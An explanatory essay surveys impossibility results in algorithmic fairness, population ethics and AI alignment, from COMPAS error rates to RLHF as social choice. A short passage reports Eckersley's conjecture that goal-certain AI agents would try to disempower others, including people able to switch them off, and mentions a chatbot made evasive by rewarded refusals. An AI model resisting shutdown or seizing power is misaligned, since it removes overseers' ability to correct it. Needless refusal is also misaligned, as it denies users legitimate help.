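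## Group fairness constraints that can leave groups worse off

Courts, lenders and hospitals use statistical predictions to make decisions about people who already exist, so nobody has to compare a life with never being born. It is still hard to say when such a system harms a group. In 2016 this question led to a public dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores US criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The program's developer, Northpointe, replied that black and white defendants rated high-risk were about equally likely to reoffend.

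Researchers responded by adding constraints to prediction systems to protect groups. A constrained system minimizes errors while keeping the difference in a chosen error rate between groups within a set limit. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) trace the idea to educational and employment tests. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers proposed several definitions of a fair test and found that the definitions could not all hold at once.

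### Why the error rates cannot all match

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that if Northpointe was right, something like ProPublica's finding had to follow. The argument uses four quantities for each group:

- The base rate, *p*, is the share of the group who will reoffend.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the system fails to flag as high-risk.
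- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags.
- Precision, PPV, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.

In a group of *N* people, the system correctly flags *p*(1 − FNR)*N*. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who will not reoffend gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

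If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and false negative rate, their false positive rates must differ. Here is an example with precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 300 | 300 |
| Reoffenders | 150 | 90 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 105 | 63 |
| Non-reoffenders | 150 | 210 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 70 | 42 |
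| False positive rate | 0.47 | 0.20 |

In the records that ProPublica used, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended within two years. If precision and false negative rates were equal for both groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders, which widened the gap in false positive rates. The identity holds whatever causes the difference in base rates. If reoffending is measured by rearrest, and the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, policing causes part of the difference.

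Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a matching theorem for scores that express probabilities. It has three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** In each group, 70 percent of the people with a score of 0.7 reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for the positive class:** Reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.
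- **Balance for the negative class:** Non-reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Suppose the average score is *y* for reoffenders and *x* for non-reoffenders in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate *p*, so *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives (*p*₁ − *p*₂)(*y* − *x*) = *p*₁ − *p*₂. If the base rates differ, *y* − *x* must be 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so every reoffender scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

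The same algebra shows how large the violations must be. Suppose the base rates are 51 and 39 percent, and a calibrated score averages 0.3 higher for reoffenders than for non-reoffenders in the second group. The between-group differences forbidden by the balance conditions must then have a weighted average of 0.12 × 0.7, or 0.084. Better prediction or closer base rates would shrink that figure, so the conflict can be mild in practice. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports that on 18 real datasets, many models approximately satisfied several conflicting fairness measures when small differences between groups were allowed. The theorem also applies only to yes-or-no outcomes. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives an example with other outcomes, where an imperfect predictor is both calibrated and balanced even though the groups' average outcomes differ.

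Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite checklist of criteria can certify that a system is fair, even when base rates are equal. Each criterion compares the groups' averages of some quantity, and as long as the groups' data differ at all, the averages of some quantity not on the checklist will differ. For example, two groups with the same average income but different spreads have different averages of squared income. By this standard, every statistical difference between groups is a potential unfairness, though many such differences harm nobody. The theorem is a good reason to distrust certificates of fairness, but it does not show that every system mistreats someone.

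Chouldechova and Kleinberg and colleagues both take base rates as given. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) let people change their behaviour in response to how a system will classify them. Suppose a tax office flags 70 percent of those who break a rule and 20 percent of those who keep it, in both groups. Breaking the rule then raises the chance of a fine by 50 percentage points. If the median cost of keeping the rule is $100 in one group and $200 in the other, fines of $200 and $400 respectively give half of each group a reason to comply. The base rates are then equal, so both precision and error rates can match across groups.

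The drawback is that people in the second group pay twice as much for the same classification. Penn and Patty acknowledge this, show that equal penalties are sometimes enough, and point out that governments already scale some penalties to income. But those penalties are heavier for the rich, while this one is heavier for people who already found it harder to comply.

### Stricter constraints and lower welfare

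Equalising an error rate can also make a group worse off. Suppose the court in the table raises its cutoff for Group A until it flags 20 percent of the group's non-reoffenders, the same rate as in Group B. Suppose this also raises the share of Group A's reoffenders that the court misses from 30 to 60 percent. The court then wrongly flags 30 people in Group A instead of 70, but misses 90 reoffenders instead of 45. If reoffenders mostly harm people in their own group, Group A may lose more from the extra crime than it gains from sparing 40 people a wrongful penalty.

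*Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2019) measures a group's welfare by the share of its members who receive a favourable label, such as loan approval. A straight boundary separates people who get the label from those who do not. The fairness constraint limits how strongly group membership correlates with a person's position relative to that boundary, which is easier to compute with than a limit on error rates.

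Tightening the constraint moves the classifier's decision boundary. At first this may change nobody's label, although the classifier fits the data less well. As the boundary moves further, it passes people one at a time, and each of them either gains or loses the favourable label. Hu and Chen prove that some of these changes take the label from one person without giving it to anyone else. They show on the Adult dataset, which comes from US census records, that a stricter constraint can be worse for men, for women and for the system's owner than a looser one. Always preferring the "fairer" classifier therefore violates the Pareto principle.

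This happens because the constraint limits only the difference between groups, which can shrink even when both groups do worse. The result shows that such losses are possible, not that they are typical. The favourable label is also an imperfect measure of welfare, since a borrower who cannot repay a loan may be worse off for getting it.

One remedy is to consider only models that no other model beats for every group. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) found that adding a fairness penalty produced models that fail this test in three classification tasks, and proposes choosing the fairest model that passes. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests another remedy, which is to require equal expected utility across groups only as long as no group ends up worse off than it would be without a fairness requirement. This prevents levelling down, but it is very restrictive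 when the good is scarce. If a college has 500 places and each group's utility depends only on how many it gets, giving one group more places means giving another fewer, so the condition would preserve whatever division the college would have made without a fairness requirement.

*Fairness under Competition* (2025) shows that a fairness constraint can work for each decision maker alone but fail when several apply it. Suppose two lenders each reject 9 percent of creditworthy applicants in one group and 30 percent in another. Both lenders reject the same people in the first group, while their rejections in the second are independent. In each group, 9 percent of creditworthy applicants therefore cannot borrow from either lender. If each lender sets its rejection rate at 20 percent for both groups and the overlap patterns stay the same, 20 percent of creditworthy applicants in the first group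 cannot borrow from either lender, compared with 4 percent in the second.

### Causal constraints in college admissions

Some researchers hoped to do better with causal definitions of fairness. One requires a college to admit the same share of each group among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and the same share of each group among those who would not. Another requires that an applicant's chance of admission be the same as if she had belonged to a different race, including the effects on her schooling and test scores. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, proved that such constraints almost always lead to policies that are worse by the standards of every decision maker in their model.

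In one example, 100,000 people apply to a college that can admit half of them. A third belong to a target group with fewer educational opportunities. Opportunities affect preparation, and both affect test scores, but the college sees only an applicant's score and race. If admitted, an applicant with the target group's average preparation would graduate with probability 0.50, compared with 0.73 for an applicant with the other group's average preparation.

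Each decision maker scores an admission by the applicant's probability of graduating, plus a bonus if the applicant belongs to the target group. Decision makers differ only in the size of the bonus, which may be zero. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if they would all prefer another policy within the same limit on places. Nilforoshan and colleagues calculated the best policy under each causal constraint, using a bonus of 0.25. In every case, a different policy would have produced both more graduates and a more diverse class.

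The constraint about belonging to a different race has the especially odd result that the college must choose applicants by lottery, with the same chance for everyone. If an applicant has the highest chance of admission, that chance must equal the average chance of people in the other group with the scores she might have had there. An average can equal the maximum only if every number in it does. She could have had any score in the other group, so everyone in that group must have the same chance as she does. The same argument, applied to a member of that group, shows that everyone in her own group must have this chance too. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and age had no causal connection to race, it could select by age but still not by test score.

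The college could improve on a lottery by admitting the top half of each group by test score. This would admit the same number of applicants from the target group and produce more graduates. The college could then give a few more places to the target group and still have more graduates than under the lottery.

The general theorem holds because there are more constraints than cutoffs to adjust. A policy that is not dominated must set a cutoff for each group and admit the applicants whose chance of graduating is above it. With two groups, the number of places fixes one cutoff, and equal admission rates among future graduates fix the other. No cutoff is left to equalize admission rates among applicants who would not graduate, so those rates match only by coincidence. The ordinary requirement of equal error rates has the same problem.

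If there are finitely many combinations of traits and outcomes, the share of people with each combination describes a population. "Almost always" then means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible populations, so a population drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being an exception. With three combinations, for example, the possible populations form a triangle, and the exceptions might be a line across it, which has no area. For infinitely many combinations, Nilforoshan and colleagues use a generalisation called prevalence. They also assume that no large block of applicants has exactly the same value to a decision maker.

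This does not show that the loss is large, and a population close to an exception may lose very little. The model also leaves out anyone who values the constraint for its own sake, much as Kaplow and Shavell's theorem counts only welfare. The better policies use a separate cutoff for each group, so a college that must ignore race could not adopt them. The lottery result is the most damaging, because few supporters of the constraint presumably wanted test scores to be ignored.

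### Checking that no group loses

A more modest rule is that using information about group membership should not make predictions worse for any group. Hospitals often add characteristics such as sex or age to a model on the assumption that patients who supply them will get more accurate predictions. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (*When Personalization Harms Performance*, 2022) showed that some groups get less accurate predictions. For example, adding age and sex to a model that predicts sleep apnoea reduced errors overall but increased them for older women and younger men.

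Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022), in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, found the same in the Adult data. Adding sex, race and immigration status to the model cut the overall error rate from 19.5 to 19.3 percent but raised it from 21.6 to 24.4 percent for non-white men who were residents. If the true error rates were known, each group could have whichever model served it better. But *k* yes-or-no characteristics divide people into 2<sup>*k*</sup> groups, so as *k* grows, each group soon has too few people to measure its error rates reliably.

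Monteiro Paes and colleagues consider tests that must tell a model that harms some group from one that improves accuracy for every group by at least ε. A test can approve a harmful model or reject a beneficial one. With *d* groups of *m* people, the probabilities of these two mistakes in the worst case add up to at least

1 − (1 + 4ε²)<sup>*m*/2</sup>/√*d*.

Guessing makes the two error probabilities sum to 1. With data on all 8 billion people and a required gain of one percentage point, the bound on this sum jumps from 0.13 for 18 characteristics to 0.97 for 19. With 50,000 records, which is more typical in medicine, reliable testing is limited to three characteristics. Monteiro Paes and colleagues define the error as the average of the two probabilities, but guessing gives an average of 0.5, so a bound of 0.97 makes sense only for the sum.

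Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, tightened the bound and extended it to groups of unequal size and to numerical predictions. For 50,000 records and an average error of at most 25 percent, their formula lowers the limit from three characteristics to one. But this figure assumes an extreme worst case, in which the two models make opposite predictions about everyone. If they disagree about only one person in ten, the same method gives a limit of four.

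Even so, real datasets can be too small to test reliably whether a model improves accuracy for every group. Cornelis and colleagues used hospital records to predict whether patients would stay more than three days. Adding age and race to the model produced about 15 more errors among the 696 non-white patients aged 18 to 45. Any test for an improvement of 0.2 percentage points in every group would have had an average error of at least 40 percent in the worst case. When the model instead predicted the length of the stay, accuracy improved for all four groups, and the lower bound on the test's worst-case average error was below 5 percent.

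A rule against harming any group must therefore assign the burden of proof. If the hospital must show that no group is made worse off, it may have to give up improvements for most patients. If patients must show that their group is made worse off, the smallest groups will seldom succeed, because there is the least data about them.

### Error rates as a measure of harm

The main objection to these constraints is that an error rate is a poor measure of harm. Penn and Patty point out that error rates don't specify whose errors matter or how much harm an error does. Suppose a high-risk rating in the table adds 12 months to a sentence. Group A's non-reoffenders would then serve an average of 5.6 extra months, and Group B's 2.4. Chouldechova notes that some programmes use risk scores to decide who receives support. If the rating brought job training instead, Group A's non-reoffenders would receive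 more help than Group B's at the same false positive rates.

Defenders can reply that a regulator needs something measurable. Courts record ratings and arrests, but nobody records defendants' welfare, and ProPublica could compare error rates without deciding how bad a month in prison is. This is a good reason to monitor error rates but a weaker reason to make a system equalise them, since equalising them can lower welfare without anyone noticing.

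Designers can also use a proxy that is closer to harm. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* regards the standard fairness criteria as a very narrow definition of utility. Designers can instead assign a number to each combination of decision and outcome, such as −12 for detaining someone who would not have reoffended, and compare the groups' averages. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) proposes equalising welfare instead of error rates. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) identifies the best decision rules for any such numbers and any required degree of fairness, and it covers fairness standards other than equality. Other researchers measure harm to each individual relative to a default action.

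Someone still has to choose how much weight to give each harm, and people will disagree about the weights. But a court that equalises false positive rates also makes a judgement about harm, because it decides to ignore the victims of the reoffenders it misses. Explicit weights at least let advocates for those victims see how much the court counted the harm to them.

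## AI objectives and the theorems of ethics

A designer who puts an explicit weight on every harm has begun to write an objective function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a score. Eckersley argued in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) that AI systems should not make high-stakes decisions about people's lives by maximising such a score. He had in mind autonomous weapons, programs that assess defendants, and software that allocates doctors' time. Governments already use similar scores. The US Environmental Protection Agency values a statistical life by what people would pay to avoid a small risk of death, and Britain's National Health Service counts years of life weighted by their quality.

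Scores are numbers, so they rank all outcomes in a single order without cycles. Arrhenius's second theorem rules out any such order that meets four plausible conditions. Its proof uses four populations: E (1,000 people at welfare 100), F (1,000 at 101 and 999,000 at 1), G (a million at 2) and H (a million at 3).

| Comparison | Condition that requires it |
|---|---|
| F is not worse than E | Dominance Addition |
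| G is at least as good as F | Inequality Aversion |
| H is better than G | Egalitarian Dominance |
| E is at least as good as H | Quality |

No four numbers fit all four rows, so any system that scores these populations breaks at least one condition, however its designers arrived at the scores. Eckersley thought Arrow's theorem was less of a threat because an AI system may be able to compare different people's preferences.

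### Keeping a single score

Eckersley argues that the same tensions already affect decisions by bureaucracies and their software, which staff are often too slow to question. This is his answer to the possible objection that present systems make only small changes to the world. However, he doesn't work through a small decision that leads to a cyclic ranking of populations, and a system that only allocates hospital beds may never have to compare populations of different sizes.

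Letting the system learn its objective from people doesn't help if it still learns a single score. If people who accept all four conditions compare the populations two at a time, their answers form a cycle, so training has to override one of those answers. Eckersley adds that pooling the preferences of people alive today may favour them over future people.

Designers could also look for an exchange rate between total and average welfare. For example, a score could add average welfare to one eight-billionth of total welfare. For 8 billion people at welfare 10, each part contributes 10, so the score is 20. For 800 billion people at welfare 1, the average contributes 1 and the total contributes 100, so this world scores 101 even though each person is much worse off. A rate that balances the two parts at today's population lets the total dominate as the population grows. Eckersley thinks that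 more complicated formulas, and schemes in which ethical theories vote in an imaginary parliament, have versions of the same problem.

Another response is to accept one unwelcome conclusion, such as the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley called this irresponsible while there is so little agreement about which one to accept. But a system that has to act will favour some of the theorems' conditions over others whatever its designers say, and if the designers state openly which ones they chose, people can at least object.

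Eckersley's argument covers only systems that rank outcomes by a single score. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that rationality doesn't require such a ranking, that maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable, and that many deployed systems are too approximate for the theory to describe them fully. This limits Eckersley's claim about objective functions, but a system without a score still has to choose. If its options are E, F, G and H, every choice is wrong under the rules in Arrhenius's argument about permissibility.

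### Leaving comparisons open

Eckersley preferred to make the objective uncertain. One way to do this is with a partial ranking, which can leave two outcomes unranked relative to each other. He thought this described someone torn between two values better than calling her indifferent did.

His first theorem shows that a system must leave at least two comparisons in the circle open. If it leaves only the comparison between E and H open, it still ranks F at least as good as E, G at least as good as F, and H better than G. By transitivity, H is then better than E, so that comparison isn't open after all. The same argument applies to any other single comparison, because the rest of the circle always settles it.

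Two gaps in the ranking are enough to break a single circle. If the system leaves F unranked against both E and G, it can still rank E as at least as good as H, and H as better than G. But F must then be unranked against H too. If F were at least as good as H, it would be better than G, and if H were at least as good as F, E would also be at least as good as F. In a circle of a hundred outcomes, two neighbouring gaps leave the outcome between them unranked against all 99 others.

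The system still does not meet all four conditions. It can leave E and F unranked without violating Dominance Addition, which says only that F is not worse than E. But Inequality Aversion requires G to be at least as good as F, so a system that leaves F and G unranked does not satisfy it. Eckersley calls this "uncertain satisfaction", but it is a milder kind of failure, in which the system does not endorse a condition but does not contradict it either.

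The proof of the second theorem doesn't assume completeness, which is the condition that any two populations can be compared. Thornley notes in a forum comment that later theorems by Arrhenius relax both completeness and transitivity, so they still apply to an agent with a partial ranking. Thornley's own theorem about risk doesn't assume completeness either.

Derek Parfit hoped to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion with a similar idea. He thought some populations, like the scholar's and the artist's careers in Sakamoto's example, can't be ranked precisely. If each small step from excellent lives to more numerous, slightly less good ones produces a population that is only "imprecisely equally good", the steps need not lead to the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, grants that this might work if each step loses some of the best things in life.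 But the last population could contain just as many of those things and much more suffering, and he thinks other arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion are harder to block.

Parfit at first attributed the imprecision to differences in population size. At Arrhenius's urging, he eventually attributed it to conflicts between values, such as quality of life and total welfare. F and G are the same size, so only the later version could leave them unranked.

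### Probabilities over rankings

The objective can also be uncertain by assigning probabilities to complete rankings, so that the system is, say, 70 percent sure that one outcome is better than another. Eckersley ignores exact ties. Every complete ranking of E, F, G and H then breaks at least one of the four comparisons. The probabilities of breaking each comparison add up to the expected number of broken ones, so their sum is at least 1, and at least one of them is 1/4 or more. For a circle of *n* outcomes, the same reasoning gives 1/*n*. The system can do no better than spread its doubt evenly:

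| Ranking, best first | Probability | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| H, G, F, E | 25% | Quality |
| E, H, G, F | 25% | Dominance Addition |
| F, E, H, G | 25% | Inequality Aversion |
| G, F, E, H | 25% | Egalitarian Dominance |

Few people would want this spread of doubt, since it gives a 25 percent chance that a population is worse even though everyone in it is better off. Someone certain of Egalitarian Dominance has to divide the doubt among the other three conditions, so at least one of them will have a one-in-three chance of failing. The bound also weakens as the circle of comparisons gets longer. With a hundred steps, each comparison could be 99 percent likely to hold, much as each ticket in Moberger's lottery is likely to lose.

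The probabilities don't determine what to do. If the system averages over the rankings to produce one overall score, it has a complete ranking again and, as Thornley notes, the theorem still applies. If it instead picks whichever of two options is more likely to be better, the system in the table prefers F to E, G to F, H to G and E to H, each with 75 percent confidence. Its choices then form a cycle even though its probabilities are consistent, as they can in majority voting with three voters.

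### Choosing between unranked options

Eckersley lists several strategies for options that the system can't rank: do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, search for a clearly better option, treat the options as equally good, or do research to break the tie. He admits that none is ideal.

Treating unranked options as equally good can lead to a loss. The system that leaves F unranked could swap E for F and then F for G, even though it ranks G below E. Choosing at random carries the same risk. The system could avoid the loss by keeping a record of the options it gave up and rejecting anything worse, but then its permissible options would depend on its history. Asking a supervisor is sensible when the supervisor knows more than the system, but a supervisor who accepts all four conditions can still lead it through the whole cycle, one answer at a time.

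A theory could also hold that in such cases no act is either right or wrong. *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* finds this unsatisfactory because people want guidance in exactly these cases.

Doing nothing is one of a system's options, and whether it is safe depends on what happens if the system does not act. If E is what will happen without intervention, a system that does nothing has chosen E over the other three. A hospital system that gives no recommendation may leave a patient untreated. *Constitutional AI* (2022), which describes a way to train chatbots using written principles, notes that an assistant answering "I don't know" to everything would be harmless but useless. An earlier assistant had become evasive because raters rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. Eckersley accepts that a system with an uncertain objective will sometimes violate the conditions, "at least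 by inaction".

He also hoped that uncertainty would make powerful systems less dangerous. He conjectured that agents certain of an open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others, while uncertain agents will try to disempower only those who probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He proved neither conjecture, and the exception in the second could be large, because people who can switch an agent off threaten almost any objective it might turn out to have.

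### Training on human feedback

Developers train chatbots partly by asking people which of two responses is better. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then adjust the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) treated the people giving feedback as voters and applied Arrow's and Sen's theorems. He concluded that no voting rule can align such a system while respecting democratic norms, and that no system trained democratically can respect every user's private ethical preferences. He recommended that developers disclose their voting rules and build systems for particular groups of users.

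Mishra's example for Sen's theorem doesn't produce the conflict between individual rights and shared preferences. Two people rank three statements about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it is not (2), and that the matter is complicated (3). Their rankings are 3, 1, 2 and 2, 3, 1, and respecting both their rights and their shared preferences gives the consistent order 2, 3, 1. The conflict would appear if the second person ranked them 1, 2, 3. Suppose the first person has the final say between 1 and 3, and the second between 2 and 3. Then 3 beats 1 and 2 beats 3, but both people prefer 1 to 2.

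Sen's theorem also applies poorly here. What a chatbot tells everyone is not a private matter like the colour of someone's walls, and if each user can get different answers, nobody has to choose one answer for all. Many people do care what other people's chatbots say, as Prude cared about what Lewd read, so a conflict can still arise. But Sen proved only that some patterns of preference produce a conflict, which does not imply Mishra's claim that every system trained on feedback will be misaligned with every user in some respect.

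Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, list further ways this training differs from an election. Voters rank a fixed list of candidates, whereas each person giving feedback compares only a few of an unlimited number of possible responses, and the reward model must also score responses that nobody has seen. They warn against inferring from Arrow's theorem that democratic input is hopeless. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) says that a rule limited to rankings usually has to relax Arrow's third condition, which requires the order of two options to depend only on how people rank those two.

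Reward training already relaxes it. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) consider an idealised case with unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for each response. The standard method then ranks responses by how often each beats a randomly drawn alternative. This is the Borda rule, which is equivalent to awarding points for places in each person's ranking. The method converts the gap between two scores into a probability that someone prefers the first response. In the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted rate, so the scores rank responses by their actual win rates.

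Suppose 60 percent of people rank three responses ABC and 40 percent rank them BCA. A beats each of the others 60 percent of the time. B beats A 40 percent of the time and always beats C, for an average of 70 percent, so B gets the highest score. Without C, A would win. Arrow's contradiction therefore doesn't arise, but the result depends on which responses the developer included. In this case the rule protects the minority, because 40 percent of people rank A last and no one ranks B last.

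Real reward models can't adjust each score separately, and this creates a problem that Arrow's theorem doesn't cover. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that training can score one response above another even when everyone prefers the second, which violates the Pareto principle. They studied linear models, which score a response by adding up its weighted features. The same weights determine every score, so fitting many other comparisons can put this pair in the wrong order. Ge and colleagues designed rules that avoid such failures in linear models, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes an algorithm that makes them rarer.

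Applying a rule against harming groups also requires knowing how much is at stake for each person. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison from each person isn't enough to distinguish a population that hardly cares from one split between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per person can be enough under some assumptions about the structure of preferences. But better data would not remove every impossibility. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) proves versions of Arrow's theorem for procedures that generalise from a sample, and traces the contradiction to issues that can form a cycle.

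### Groups with no acceptable action in common

In *Mission Impossible*, Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use a simpler model in which each cultural group marks every action in a given context as acceptable or unacceptable. A policy is universally aligned if every action it might take is acceptable to every group. To rule out empty refusals, they require each action to be acceptable to at least one group. They conclude that once groups disagree, no policy can align with all of them.

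The stated assumption, that one group accepts some action and another rejects it, is too weak to support this conclusion. If the first group accepts *a* and *b*, and the second accepts only *b*, the groups disagree about *a*, but a policy of always choosing *b* satisfies both. The conclusion requires a context in which no action is acceptable to every group, and it follows immediately if there is one. How often such contexts occur is an empirical question.

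Habib and colleagues' second result is that aggregation can fail every group. Suppose each of *N* groups accepts only one action, no two groups accept the same one, and the policy chooses among these actions with equal probability. Every group then risks an action it finds unacceptable. Habib and colleagues say that maximising welfare leads to this lottery, but any mixture of the *N* actions satisfies the same number of groups on average, so the lottery comes from wanting to give the groups equal chances.

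A third version replaces the yes-or-no judgements with degrees. Suppose each group rates its favourite action 1 and every other action 0.1, and counts a policy as aligned if its average rating is at least 0.4. With three groups, an equal lottery over their favourite actions gives each group an average of exactly 0.4. With four, the average falls to 0.325, and every group counts the policy as misaligned. The example assumes there is no compromise action, such as one that every group rates 0.5, which would satisfy them all.

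Habib and colleagues propose designing procedures for settling disagreements openly instead of looking for one correct set of values. They want tests of whether a system overrides minorities or lets one group dictate, and data on which actions people find acceptable, which they would veto and which they can't compare. This would make conflicts easier to see, but a procedure that honours every veto can leave no permissible action, just as conflicting floors can in Ruan's proposal.

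### Advice that anyone can read

An AI system can also face a conflict between groups because it doesn't know whom it is helping. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, model a defender and an attacker in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Both have limited computing power, and a more powerful AI gives advice. They prove that three conditions can't all hold:

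- The advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy.
- In at least one game, the attacker still can't work out his.
- The AI gives both players the same advice, with everything they need to interpret it.

The theorem holds because one side's best strategy reveals the other's. Suppose a defender can guard one of two sites against an attacker, and she loses 1 if site A falls and 3 if site B falls. Her best strategy is to guard B three-quarters of the time, which makes her expected loss 0.75 whichever site he attacks. He can then find his own best strategy by solving for the mixture that makes her expected loss the same whichever site she guards, which is to attack A three-quarters of the time. Finding either strategy from scratch is easy with two sites but much harder in large games, mainly because it is hard to find which actions to use at all. Except in rare degenerate games,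 the defender's strategy reveals which actions the attacker should use, so he only has to solve some linear equations. Mattsson and colleagues assume that he can do this, and that he can compute anything she can.

The conditions measure what the attacker can compute, not the harm to the defender. In the example, a defender who follows the advice loses 0.75 on average whatever the attacker knows. In other games she would lose the benefit of mistakes he might otherwise have made, and defenders who ignored the advice could suffer more. The first condition is also very demanding because it covers every game, so an AI that withheld advice about one class of hard games would violate it. Mattsson and colleagues say their computational model doesn't make clear how to measure the trade-off between helpfulness and harm, for instance whether giving up a little helpfulness could prevent all the harm.

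An AI that says nothing satisfies the second and third conditions if the attacker needs help. To satisfy the first two conditions, the AI has to distinguish attackers from defenders. Developers can vet users or have the system ask questions that a defender could answer more easily than an attacker, but an attacker has a reason to imitate a defender if the advice is worth the effort.

Mattsson and colleagues also consider an AI that knows facts the players don't. Such an AI can sometimes help only the defender. In one game, four situations are equally likely, and knowing the situation helps the defender in two and the attacker in the other two. The defender wins half the time if the AI always identifies the situation or never does, but three-quarters of the time if it identifies the situation only when that helps her.

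Selective silence can backfire outside zero-sum games, however. Suppose a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the AI can prove which. Without the AI, the attacker makes a minor attack and the defender's payoff is 2. When she is strong, an AI that wants to help will reveal it, because the attacker then leaves her alone and she gets 3. But when the AI is silent, the attacker can infer that she is weak, and he launches a major attack that leaves her with −10. Her average payoff falls to −3.5, so she would be better off if the AI could commit to saying nothing whether she is strong or weak.

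## The argument that a constraint on doing harm forbids almost all action

An agent that must not harm anyone might seem safest doing nothing. In *The Paralysis Argument* (2019, published in a journal in 2021), MacAskill and Mogensen argue that widely held moral views require people to do almost nothing. They aim the argument at non-consequentialists, who deny that consequences alone make an act right or wrong. MacAskill and Mogensen consider the conclusion absurd, and so a reason to revise the views that lead to it.

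The argument is not an impossibility theorem. It relies on claims about causes and on judgements about cases, and a critic can dispute each premise:

1. Everyday acts change who will be born, and through those people they cause a vast number of harms and benefits that nobody can foresee.
2. The agent has no more reason to expect benefits than harms among these effects, and no reason to expect fewer harms if she stays at home.
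3. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing an equal harm, and stronger than reasons to provide an equal benefit.
4. Reasons to provide a benefit are no stronger than reasons to allow one.
5. The distant effects of going out are things the agent does, while those of sitting still are things she allows.
6. The unforeseeable effects matter far more than the foreseeable ones.

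If all this is true, she should do as little as possible.

### From a drive to a death

Someone who drives to the supermarket slightly delays other people. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and since about 200 million sperm compete, even a tiny delay is likely to change which child it is. Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*, assume that a person lives for 30,000 days and has two children, which is one conception per 15,000 days. An outing that delays 15,000 people should therefore change about one conception. MacAskill and Mogensen use a more cautious figure of 700,000 days in place of 15,000. On that figure, a drive that delays 7,000 people has about a 1 percent chance of changing a conception, and their argument requires only a significant risk of doing so.

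The new child changes other people's days in turn. Wiblin and Harris estimate that after one or two centuries, almost everyone alive will be someone who would not have existed without that one drive. Some of these people will cause fatal car crashes, and some of the people who would have existed instead would also have caused them. On this estimate, one drive causes hundreds of early deaths and prevents about as many.

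For the moral step, MacAskill and Mogensen compare the drive to rolling enchanted dice. In Wiblin and Harris's simpler version, each roll earns you $10, an even number saves someone's life, and an odd number kills someone else. Most people would refuse to roll.

Under the fourth premise, the credit for doing good does not cancel the blame for doing harm. MacAskill and Mogensen defend this with another case. You can use the only vial of a drug to save one patient, or let someone else use it to save five patients whom you cannot reach. Clearly you should let the five be saved. But if actively benefiting people took priority over allowing them to benefit, as strongly as not doing harm takes priority over preventing it, you would have to save the one yourself.

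### The arithmetic

Suppose that harms count double if the agent causes them and once if she only allows them, and that all benefits count once. If the drive causes an expected 1,000 units of harm and 1,000 of benefit, its balance is 1,000 − 2 × 1,000, or −1,000. If she stays at home, the expected amounts are the same but she only allows them, so the balance is 0. Groceries worth one unit are not enough to make driving the better option. They would still not be enough if the harms she causes counted only 1.01 times as much as benefits, because the drive's balance without the groceries would be −10.

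This calculation doubles every harm separately. One could instead offset each person's harms against her benefits and double only her net loss. Or one could double only a fall in her prospects, meaning her expected welfare before the act.

| How the 1,000 units of harm and 1,000 of benefit fall | Doubling every harm | Doubling each person's overall loss | Doubling each person's loss of prospects |
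|---|---|---|---|
| The same 1,000 people each lose 1 and gain 1 | −1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 people lose 1 and 1,000 others gain 1, with everyone equally likely to do either | −1,000 | −1,000 | 0 |
| 1,000 people lose 1 and 1,000 others gain 1, and the agent knows who | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 |

Driving to the supermarket resembles the case in the middle row. Letting benefits to a person offset harms to the same person does not help, because someone who dies in a crash receives no compensating benefit. Judging the drive by people's prospects removes the penalty altogether.

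### Is the distant harm something the driver does?

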